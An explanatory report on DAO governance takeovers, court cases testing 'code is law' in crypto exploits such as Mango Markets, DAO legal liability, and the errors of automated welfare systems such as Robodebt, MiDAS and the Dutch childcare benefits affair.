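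Most of the 26 DAOs count only tokens that their owners have assigned to a delegate, or to themselves, before voting starts. In three DAOs, a single delegate had more than half of these votes. In six, at least one wallet held more tokens than all the assigned votes combined. Its owner could have assigned those tokens and submitted a proposal before the other members had time to respond.

More reassuringly, the study found that an attacker could not have bought enough tokens on Uniswap, the largest exchange run by smart contracts, to outvote all the assigned tokens in any of the DAOs. An attacker could have bought more than the usual turnout in only two. But these figures leave out exchanges run by ordinary companies, where the attackers of Compound and BonkDAO bought their votes.

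Pahari and colleagues judged that better voting rules would have prevented 16 of the same 28 incidents. In ten of these 16, the attacker had acquired tokens to win a vote. Five of those ten attacks failed, and in each failed attack somebody could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. This is evidence for a veto, though from very few cases, and having one did not always stop an attack. Yuan Finance had someone who could have cancelled the proposal against it but didn't.

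The same researchers checked their 48 DAOs for the weaknesses that the buyers had used against Compound. In fifteen, nobody could stop a malicious proposal. Only four had rules against a last-minute rush of votes, such as extending the vote when a proposal reaches its quorum late. Seven had all three of Compound's flaws: anyone could buy votes, a late rush could decide the result, and nobody could cancel a malicious proposal. Uniswap, which has one of the largest treasuries of any DAO, was among the seven.

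The study came out in July 2026, but its sample dates from May 2024, so some of these DAOs may have changed their rules since. It also left out any DAO that had held no vote in the previous six months, so a dormant project like BarnBridge would not have qualified. The 48 DAOs in the sample are probably harder to take over than those that attackers chose in 2026.

Concentrated voting power is common, but large holders do not necessarily use it to impose their will. Plöschberger and colleagues cite research by Fritsch and colleagues on Compound, Uniswap and ENS, which manages names for Ethereum addresses. In all three, a few addresses held much of the voting power but rarely overturned the result that the other voters preferred. However, most proposals are routine and give large holders little reason to fight over them, so this record is weak evidence of what will happen when a lot of money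 is at stake.

Aave held a vote in March 2026 on a $51 million budget for Aave Labs, the company that develops its software. The proposal passed with 52.6% of the vote, on a turnout of less than 8% of the tokens in circulation. Protos' *Inside DeFi 007* reports a complaint from Marc Zeller, who voted on behalf of other holders, that three large wallets linked to the company had decided the result. Zeller's firm left Aave soon afterwards. On Zeller's account, the company itself, rather than outsiders who had bought votes, outvoted everyone else to approve its own funding.

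### Is a bought majority legitimate?

Some people think BonkDAO's attacker did nothing wrong. *Exploit or Just Lax Governance?* (Castro, 2026) reports that Phil Fogel, co-founder of a financial risk company, called the attack a "hostile takeover" of an organisation whose votes cost less than its assets were worth. The lawyer Gabriel Shapiro thought the attacker had a better claim to power than many insiders, because the attacker had bought votes on the open market, while insiders often receive theirs when a project hands out its tokens. Shapiro compared the case with ENS, where a developer's controlling vote had approved moving much of the treasury into a new foundation.

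Shapiro's comparison fairly criticizes insiders, but it doesn't justify taking the treasury. Someone who buys most of a company's shares gains control of it, but the other shareholders keep their stake in its assets. When DigixDAO's token holders voted to dissolve it, they shared its ether among everyone in proportion to their tokens. BonkDAO's attacker, by contrast, had about 1% of the tokens and took the whole treasury. Patrick Quinn, another lawyer Castro interviewed, said corporate law would almost certainly invalidate a controlling shareholder's vote to take all of a company's assets. He added that it might be hard to show that someone who buys tokens owes other members the duties of a controlling shareholder. Courts have already heard the case of a trader who drained the exchange Mango Markets and called it a profitable trading strategy.

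A quorum is meant to make sure that a decision has some support among the members. BonkDAO's attacker met the quorum with newly bought tokens and sold many of them straight after the vote. A defender of the attacker could argue that members had agreed to let those who voted decide for everyone else, and that they could have read the transfer instruction and had six days to reject it. That argument ignores the purpose of the quorum, and it is weaker because the proposal's title and promises drew attention away from the transfer.

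Some DAOs don't let every proposal that wins a vote take effect. At Venus, a lending service, most of the votes cast supported a proposal to take control of the treasury, but the person or group with veto authority cancelled it.

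## Does the law accept what the code allows?

American judges have cleared traders who exploited blockchain software in two prominent cases, because prosecutors had not proved that the traders deceived anyone. Neither judge said that code replaces law. Judges have also let people sue DAOs that never registered as companies, and sometimes the DAOs' members.

### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was an exchange on the Solana blockchain with a DAO in charge of it. Its customers could borrow against the value of their accounts, including profits they had not yet cashed in. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg used it to take about $110 million that other customers had deposited:

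1. Eisenberg opened two accounts and had one sell the other more than 400 million contracts whose value followed the price of MNGO, Mango's own token.
2. He bought large amounts of MNGO on the outside exchanges from which Mango's software took its prices. Few people traded the token, so the price rose more than tenfold within an hour. Every extra cent added over $4 million to the apparent profit of the account that had bought the contracts.
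3. He used that profit as collateral to borrow other customers' money, and withdrew it.

The price then collapsed, and the collateral was soon worth far less than the loans. According to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*, Eisenberg also gained from the fall, because his other account had in effect bet on it and he could borrow against those winnings too.

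Eisenberg then bargained with the DAO through its voting system. Members rejected his first proposal, although he voted for it with tokens he had taken. They accepted a second, under which he returned about $67 million, kept more than $40 million as a reward for finding the flaw, and received a promise that members would not seek a criminal investigation. The vote could not bind prosecutors, who do not need a victim's permission to bring charges. It is also doubtful that the members agreed freely, since he was holding their money. A company behind the exchange later sued him for the rest, arguing that the settlement was made under duress.

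Eisenberg publicly defended the operation as a legal trading strategy that used the exchange as its designers built it. His lawyers returned to "code is law" at the end of his trial, according to DL News' *Eisenberg defence leans into 'code is law' in closing argument*. The jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in April 2024.

In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian set aside all three of Eisenberg's convictions, on two grounds. The judge threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, which left too little connection with the part of New York where he was tried. That ruling doesn't clear him of manipulating the price, and prosecutors could in principle try him again elsewhere.

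The judge acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because that crime requires a false representation, and the judge found none. Prosecutors said Eisenberg had implied that he would repay and that his collateral was sound by pressing a button marked "borrow". But Mango had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that its "borrow" function carried any duty to repay. Eisenberg had not misstated the value of his collateral either, since the software measured it automatically.

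Supporters of "code is law" welcomed the decision, but it depended heavily on what Mango had not put in writing. An exchange whose customers had promised to repay their loans might have a stronger case. According to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the court also considered Mango's software relevant to what users could expect of each other on Mango, but not to whether Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges were lawful.

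Prosecutors appealed and filed their arguments on 22 December 2025. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that they argue the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They also pointed to instructions in Mango's user guide for borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum health level until they repaid. They noted that people could pause or change the exchange's software, as they did after the attack, and compared it to the programs banks use to approve loans.

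The user guide is probably the prosecutors' best evidence, because it suggests that the parties had agreed to more than the code enforced. Eisenberg's lawyers could answer that the guide only described how the software worked and did not require anyone to promise anything. The appeals court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

In April 2023, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two programmers who studied at MIT, made about $25 million in 12 seconds at the expense of "sandwich" bots, automated traders that watch for people about to buy a token. A bot buys the token first, waits for the other person's purchase to push up the price, and immediately sells at a profit.

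The brothers ran several of Ethereum's validators, the computers that add new blocks of transactions to the chain. Most validators get their blocks ready-made from specialists through software called MEV-Boost. An intermediary called a relay keeps the contents of each block secret until the validator has signed for it, so the validator can't rearrange the trades inside. The brothers offered to trade tokens that rarely changed hands as bait, and the bots bought those tokens in advance. When one of the brothers' validators was due to add a block, it sent the relay a signed header containing false entries. A bug made the relay reveal the contents anyway. The brothers then replaced their bait with sales of the same tokens to the bots, leaving the bots with tokens they could hardly sell.

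Prosecutors called this a "bait and switch". The defence compared it to stealing a base in baseball, according to Blockworks' *Reasoning by analogy*. Coin Center, a group that campaigns for cryptocurrency users, went further and told the court that only the network's rules defined what validators were allowed to do. In a motion published by the law firm Steptoe, the brothers had also argued that they had no fair notice that such conduct was a crime.

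Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 because jurors could not agree after a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, as Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports. Prosecutors asked for a second trial to begin as early as February 2026. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an industry group, supported the brothers' request for an acquittal.

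Clarke acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026, ruling that prosecutors had not shown a material misrepresentation, meaning one that could influence the decision of the person who receives it. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that the false entries in the header did not change what the relay did. Clarke also found nothing false in the trades, and noted that the brothers had not placed them on a regulated market whose rules banned such conduct.

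That last point is hard to reconcile with Coin Center's position, because it implies that rules from outside the software could have changed the result. Clarke also said she was not deciding whether the brothers had acted morally or committed a crime that prosecutors had not charged, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

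The government can appeal Eisenberg's acquittal but not the brothers'. In Eisenberg's case, an appeals court could restore the jury's guilty verdict without a new trial. The brothers' jury deadlocked, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits after a deadlock. Neither decision binds other judges, but an appeals court ruling in Eisenberg's case would bind the federal trial courts of New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

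People who exploit a bug can still go to prison. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that in autumn 2026 a Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a cybersecurity consultant of fraud and money laundering over the theft of $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance. Before the trial, the consultant had argued that he did nothing malicious with the exchange's code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*. But Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told* reports that his lawyers told the jury prosecutors could not prove "whose fingers were on the keyboard", so the quick verdict is weak evidence of what jurors think about "code is law".

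### Did users agree to whatever the code does?

The argument that users consented to the code's terms is strongest where an organisation tells them in advance that the code takes precedence. The DAO's website did so in 2016, stating that the terms were those in the smart contract and that no explanation or other document could add to them. Users can inspect the program before they pay in, and it treats everyone alike. If a court could later decide that the parties had meant something else, users would lose the certainty that led many of them to choose a smart contract.

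Courts sometimes hold people to the results of automated trading. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a software fault caused trades at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange, Quoine, reversed them. Singapore's highest court held that the reversal broke the exchange's own terms, which made completed orders final. The court found that B2C2's programmer had not expected to profit from other people's mistakes, and it might have decided differently if he had. Eisenberg would find it harder to rely on this reasoning because he went looking for a flaw.

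The opposing argument is that the code records only part of what people agreed. Few users can read a smart contract, and even The DAO's developers missed the flaw in theirs. People join because of what a project's website, guides and function names lead them to expect. A court can consider such evidence in a dispute over an ordinary contract, and nothing about software prevents it from doing the same for a smart contract. The disagreement in Eisenberg's case is largely about whether Mango had given its customers anything that would create such expectations.

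BonkDAO's attacker would probably find it harder than Eisenberg did to deny making a misrepresentation. Eisenberg dealt mainly with software, whereas the BonkDAO proposal contained promises to the people voting on it.

In *All Smart Contracts Are Ambiguous* (2019), Grimmelmann argued that even the meaning of the code depends on people. What a program does depends on how the computer running it interprets the programming language. On a blockchain, the people who operate the network have to agree on that interpretation, and they can change their minds. After the 2016 fork, The DAO's contract had one result on Ethereum and another on Ethereum Classic, and nothing in the contract could settle which was right. Anyone who had agreed to be bound by the code had therefore also agreed, knowingly or not, to depend on the people who operated the network.

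This is a good answer to the claim that code removes all human judgement. It helps less with most exploits, because usually nobody disputes what the program did. Everyone agreed that Mango's software would lend against an inflated token. They disagreed about whether Mango's customers had agreed to let someone inflate the token on purpose and keep the customers' money, and the code's incompleteness matters more to that question than its ambiguity.

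### Who answers for a DAO?

A DAO that breaks the law has no directors to summon, and if it never registered anywhere, it may seem to have no legal existence. Courts have dealt with this by applying old rules about groups. In most American states, people who run a business together for profit are a general partnership even if they never meant to form one. Each partner is personally liable for all of the partnership's debts, so if it owes $1 million and only one partner has money, the creditor can collect the full amount from that partner.

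The Ooki DAO began as an attempt to avoid regulation. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, had run a company that offered trading with borrowed money without the required licence. In 2021 they handed control to a DAO, and Kistner told the community that this would make the business "future-proof" if regulators made enquiries. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) fined the founders and their company $250,000 and sued the DAO. Because the DAO had no office, the CFTC delivered the legal papers through the help box on the DAO's website and a post on its forum.

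Judge William Orrick accepted that method, though he also told the CFTC to serve the founders. He held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association. In June 2023 he ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website shut down. The case showed that a regulator can win a judgment against a DAO, but nobody came to court to defend this one or contest the CFTC's evidence, and the court did not decide whether individual voters had to pay.

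The CFTC defined the association as the token holders who voted. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, objected that this definition had no basis in the law the agency enforces and would discourage people from taking part. The definition would create a bad incentive for organisations that already struggle to get members to vote, because a holder could avoid liability by not voting while an attacker took over.

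Customers of the same business sued after a thief tricked one of its developers and stole about $55 million in 2021. In March 2023 a judge in San Diego let their case proceed, finding it plausible that the DAO was a general partnership and that holders of its governance tokens were partners.

The Lido DAO ruling exposed large investors to possible liability. Lido pools customers' ether and uses it to help run Ethereum, which earns them a return. Andrew Samuels lost money on its governance token, LDO, and sued, arguing that Lido should have registered the token as a security. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the argument that Lido was only software and could not be sued. He allowed claims against the DAO and against three investment firms, Paradigm, Dragonfly and Andreessen Horowitz, as possible general partners. He dismissed the claim against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures,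 because owning tokens was not enough by itself and Samuels had not described enough involvement in running Lido. Judges assume at this stage that the facts in the complaint are true, so Chhabria had not found that any of the firms was a partner.

Many DAOs have responded by adopting a "legal wrapper", a registered organisation that can sign contracts, pay taxes and appear in court, and that shields members from its debts. Some use foundations in places such as the Cayman Islands. Wyoming began registering DAOs as limited liability companies in 2021, and in 2024 it added a form of nonprofit association for groups of at least 100 members. Uniswap's members voted to adopt the nonprofit form in 2025.

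Wyoming's 2021 law gave a DAO's smart contracts priority over most conflicting terms in its founding articles. That comes close to "code is law", but only for conflicts among the DAO's own rules. Members who commit fraud are still responsible for it. A legal wrapper also gives a court someone to send an order to, but that person can return money only if the code, or the people who control it, will release the funds.

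## How did automated benefits systems repeat one error thousands of times?

Benefit claimants cannot choose a different welfare office, so claiming benefits does not mean they agreed to whatever the code does. Between 2013 and 2019, agencies in Australia, Michigan and Arkansas used software that wrongly demanded money from people or wrongly cut their care.

These systems contained different kinds of error, and each needs a different repair. In a policy error, officials choose a bad rule and the software applies it as they intended. In a translation error, the rule may be acceptable but the program does something else. In a data error, the program works but uses wrong facts. Testing a program against its specification can catch translation errors, but it won't catch a bad policy that the program carries out correctly.

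### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme that ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and tried to recover overpaid benefits. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, and the more they earned, the less they received for that fortnight. Employers separately told the tax office how much they had paid each worker. The software compared the two records using a method called income averaging.

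Take someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefits, truthfully reporting no income:

1. The tax office's records show that the person earned A$26,000 that year.
2. The software divides this by 26 and assumes that the person earned A$1,000 every fortnight.
3. For each fortnight on benefits, it compares the assumed A$1,000 with the reported zero and finds a discrepancy.
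4. It sends a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the tax office's figure.
5. If it receives no satisfactory answer, it recalculates the benefit as though the person had earned A$1,000 each fortnight, and demands the difference.

Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (the real formula was more complicated). An income of A$1,000 would reduce it to A$50. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all. With a 10% penalty, a person who owes nothing gets a bill for A$6,435.

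The tax office's total is correct, but dividing it by 26 moves half the wages into months when the person had no job. Averaging is harmless for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but few people on benefits do. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, fewer than 3% of people on youth payments who had earnings had a stable income over the year, compared with about 5% on the main unemployment benefit and 5% to 10% on parenting payments.

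Poor data made the problem worse. The software often averaged pay over the period the employer had reported, and employers could report the whole financial year instead of the dates worked. With the right dates, the software would have divided the A$26,000 in the example by 13 fortnights, arrived at the true wage and found no debt. But averaging would still have produced errors for casual workers whose hours changed from one fortnight to the next.

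Australia's Social Security Act bases these benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy (2021) declared that the government could not validly decide that someone owed a debt if its only evidence was an average taken from tax records. The average might have been enough if the government also had evidence that the person earned a steady wage. The government needed proof before it demanded money, even though some people with averaged debts had been overpaid. When officials recalculated from payslips, a number of these people owed at least as much as the government had already taken.

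Averaging was a policy error, because the programmers built what the Department of Human Services wanted. It also relied on a misreading of the Act, which was in the department's plans before anyone wrote the software. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

The government had compared benefit records with tax records for years before Robodebt. Officials used to treat a discrepancy as a reason to investigate, according to the overview of the public inquiry into the scheme (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023; much of the overview is reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing cases where the discrepancy was large and an overpayment seemed likely. An officer read the file, contacted the person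 and, if that did not settle the matter, asked employers for more specific payment records. Under Robodebt, a discrepancy became a debt unless the person disproved it. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

Disproving a debt could be very hard. The letters asked about wages from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website. Many letters went to former recipients at addresses they had left. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department had reason to expect that most debts would be based on averages.

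Replying could also backfire. Some people logged on and confirmed the correct total for the year, but were not warned that the software would average it. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts calculated by averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The software also had translation errors. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice if an employer's name appeared differently in the two records. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* include a whistleblower's complaint that staff were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence the person had already supplied. Fixing these faults would have made the debts more consistent, but most would still have been based on averaged income.

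Justice Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. A tribunal rejected the use of averages as the only proof of a debt in about 29 individual cases. The government then stopped using this method on 19 November 2019, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report*. Eight days later, it conceded in a test case that a debt based only on averages was invalid.

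In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. A class action settlement added A$112 million in 2021. The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had not seen, and two victims set out to challenge the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million in costs. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that it would be the largest class action settlement in the country's history.

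Justice Beach approved the Robodebt settlement on 23 June 2026, when about 116,000 people had registered (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). People who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any further loss, or ask for an individual assessment, which may pay more. The settlement also covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. Services Australia expects fixed payments to be made between October 2026 and March 2027 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). Individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

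### MiDAS

In Michigan, the software also accused people of fraud. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

A federal appeals court described how MiDAS worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), taking the claimants' account as true because the case was at an early stage. MiDAS searched for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. When it found one, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that claimants had stopped checking once they were back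 at work. If a claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS automatically recorded a finding of fraud.

The claimants also alleged that MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so someone who worked for the first half and claimed benefits for the second would appear to have hidden wages. Robodebt made the same error over a longer period, but Michigan drew a harsher conclusion from it.

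Fraud requires intent to deceive, and neither a mismatch nor an unanswered questionnaire shows it. An employer may have typed the wrong figure, and the claimant may never have seen the questions. Treating silence as proof of intent was a policy error. The people accused had to repay the benefits with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, so a person who had received $5,000 could owe $25,000 before interest. The state collected by taking wages and tax refunds.

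A review of about 22,000 cases, made public in December 2016, found that 93% of the fraud findings MiDAS had made on its own were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). When the agency finished checking the rest in 2017, the error rate was 85% across 40,195 fully automated findings and 44% across another 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so their involvement may not explain the whole gap. A 44% error rate is still far too high for accusations of fraud, and it suggests that many staff accepted what the computer had flagged.

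In autumn 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking the results. It later refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action by people the agency had wrongly accused.

Auditors have since found a different fault in the fraud software. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that over 20 months the agency set penalties too low about half the time and may have failed to impose another $840 million. The auditors blamed incorrect programming, which makes this an error of translation. A claimant whose penalty is too small has no reason to appeal, so an agency that relied on complaints to find its mistakes would probably never find this one. In *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (December 2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency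 promised to replace the system.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people wash, eat and move about, so they can live at home instead of in a nursing home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used their own judgement to decide how many hours of care the person needed. The state then gave that decision to an algorithm. A nurse still interviewed each person, but the algorithm used the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, each with a set number of hours.

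Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been receiving 56 hours of care a week. After her nurse entered the assessment answers, the computer cut this to 32, although Dobbs's condition had not improved. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the nurse could not explain the reduction.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people who had lost care, and two errors in translating the algorithm into software came out during the litigation. The company that installed the software had used a version of the algorithm that did not properly account for diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. The people affected could see that their hours had fallen, but they had little chance of spotting the errors because the program also cut hours for people whose cases it handled correctly. Finding the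 errors required comparing the program with the algorithm it was supposed to follow.

The data also contained errors. Lecher describes an assessor who recorded that a person had no foot problems because the foot had been amputated. A nurse setting the hours would have known what that answer meant, but the software counted it as a lower need for help.

Correcting the code would still have left open whether the state should have used the algorithm this way. Only about 60 of a person's symptoms and circumstances affected the result, and a nurse could no longer add hours for anything else. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who led the algorithm's design, has said it was meant to share out limited care fairly, not to calculate how much each person needed. Fairness was a serious reason for the change, since two nurses might give similar people very different hours, but an algorithm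 can treat people consistently and still give all of them too little care.

In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's highest court upheld an order that stopped the department from using the algorithm on the people who had sued. In May 2018, a judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice. The ruling did not depend on whether the software's results were right, so the state could introduce another automated assessment if it followed the correct procedure. It began using a new one in 2019.

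### Was the software to blame?

There is a good case that Robodebt was a political failure and the computers were incidental, because better software would not have stopped people who were determined to run the scheme. Ministers wanted savings and spoke of cracking down on welfare cheats. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention income averaging or the legal warning about it, and said the method of assessing income would not change. When newspapers reported false debts in early 2017, ministers defended the scheme.

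Evidence that officials acted dishonestly has grown. In 2021, Justice Murphy thought a blunder was a more likely explanation than a conspiracy, but did not have the documents the royal commission later obtained. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled another department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and the other misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the four other people referred to it, and did not recommend prosecuting anyone because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal trial.

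People can also cause this kind of injustice by applying a bad rule by hand. In 2015, before the online system opened, the department's staff ran a manual version of Robodebt that also used tax records to raise debts against people who did not respond. In the Netherlands, officials helped wrongly pursue thousands of parents over childcare benefits.

Robodebt needed automation to reach its scale. The department planned to review 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, that would have taken 43 years. Officers had already reviewed the files most likely to contain large overpayments, so most of what remained was probably not worth an officer's time. The expected savings depended on handling those cases with almost no staff. Without automation, ministers could still have demanded savings, but they would have had to pay for many more investigators or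 accept far fewer debts.

Automation also removed the people most likely to notice that a debt made no sense. An officer who opened the file in the earlier example would have seen that the job ended halfway through the year. Staff who worked on Robodebt did raise concerns, but the system kept producing the same debts. The royal commission called it "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that the commission singled out the removal of human intervention as a key factor. Michigan's figures also suggest that human intervention matters, although they show that a weak human check provides little protection.

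The errors were easier to correct because they were all the same. Once the government gave in, a single legal concession covered every debt based on averages alone, and officials could search their records for the people affected. If hundreds of officers had each made different mistakes, someone would have had to reopen the files one at a time. Refunds began in July 2020, and the government had repaid A$707.9 million by the time of the first settlement.

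The royal commission recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. Publication would probably have exposed Robodebt's error quickly, because anyone could have tested income averaging on a person who had worked for half a year. In Arkansas, it would have exposed the coding errors only if the state had published the program it was running, because the written algorithm did not contain them.

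## Why did wrongly accused people wait years to be heard?

An appeal can fix a wrong decision only if the person receives notice of it, learns the reasons for it and sees the evidence, and a reviewer then has the power to change the result. If the same mistake has affected other people, somebody must also correct their cases, including those of people who never complained. In Michigan the process often failed at the start, because many claimants never saw the fraud questionnaires. Dutch parents accused over childcare benefits knew about the demands against them, and many went to court, but for years the judges sided with the tax office.

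### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare, and they pay the rest themselves. The tax office pays the benefit in advance and settles the final amount later. Until 2019, parents who could not prove they had paid their full share lost the right to any of the benefit.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit is €10,000. The parent owes the other €2,000 but can prove paying only €1,500. A proportional rule would cut the benefit by about €417, because the parent can account for €11,500 of the €12,000. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent had to repay the full €10,000. Over several years, these demands could reach tens of thousands of euros. The tax office refused payment plans to many parents it classed as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

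From 2013 the tax office used a model to score applications for risk, and an official reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official was not told why an application had scored highly, so the official could not have told the parent. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax office argued that it needed nationality to check whether applicants were lawfully resident, a condition of the benefit. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the office could have checked residence without it, and called its use in the model discriminatory. The tax office had removed nationality from the model in October 2018. Marnix van Rij, the minister for tax, later admitted that institutional racism was a problem at the tax office, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefits affair recovery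 operation is ‘stuck’* (2022).

The model influenced who came under suspicion, but it did not set the size of the debts. Officials also picked out families without using the model. In 2014, they stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency, without first examining each case.

Parents who objected often could not find out which document was missing, and some waited for an answer far longer than the law allowed. When parents later asked for their files, officials sent many of them pages almost entirely blacked out. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, wrote in an internal memo that the office had treated the childminding agency's families wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

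Parents who reached a judge usually lost. The Council of State, which has the last word in Dutch benefit disputes, held for years that the law did not allow the tax office to reduce a repayment, however small the parent's mistake. Lower courts mostly followed it, and the tax office could cite these rulings when criticised. On 23 October 2019 the Council changed its position and held that the office could consider the consequences for a family, and that a parent who had paid part of the costs could keep a proportional part of the benefit.

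The judges changed their reading of the law without a new law being passed, which suggests that the old reading was never the only one possible. This weakens a possible defence of the earlier rulings, that politicians had wanted strict enforcement against fraud and that judges should not soften a law because they dislike its results. The judges later apologised to the parents.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, parliament, the tax office and the courts. The government resigned the following month. It had already promised to pay each affected parent at least €30,000 after only a brief check, because full assessments would take years.

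The full assessments did take years. The tax ministry's recovery organisation finished assessing more than 69,000 registrations at the end of 2025, according to a government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. Parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment can claim more, and many of them are still waiting. One route, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, handles about 300 claims a month but would need to handle 675 to meet the government's target of every eligible parent receiving an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). In *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, Moinat (2026), a member of parliament, put the wait before the foundation takes up a claim at 180 days. Sandra Palmen is the minister trying to speed this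 up.

Paying people after a brief check got money to some victims sooner, but many payments went to the wrong people. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC found that at least 20,000 parents who were not victims had received €30,000 or more, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). These parents do not have to pay the money back. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and that the extra cases delayed help for the real victims.

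Money cannot undo all the harm done to these families. Child protection authorities took more than 1,100 children of affected parents into care, though that figure does not show how many would have stayed at home without the debts. The government had promised to re-examine all these removals, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that this would not happen for the time being.

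On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to the children of one parent, who had faced large repayment demands covering eight years. The tax office had also deducted money from the family's other benefits, so each new demand left them less to live on. The court said officials should have considered the children's interests. But according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the court called the case exceptional and did not extend the ruling to all children in the affair.

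### Care budgets that people could not challenge

In 2011 Idaho cut the budgets that help adults with developmental disabilities live in the community instead of an institution. Some of them sued the following year in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Their lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union write in ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state called its reasons for the cuts "trade secrets".

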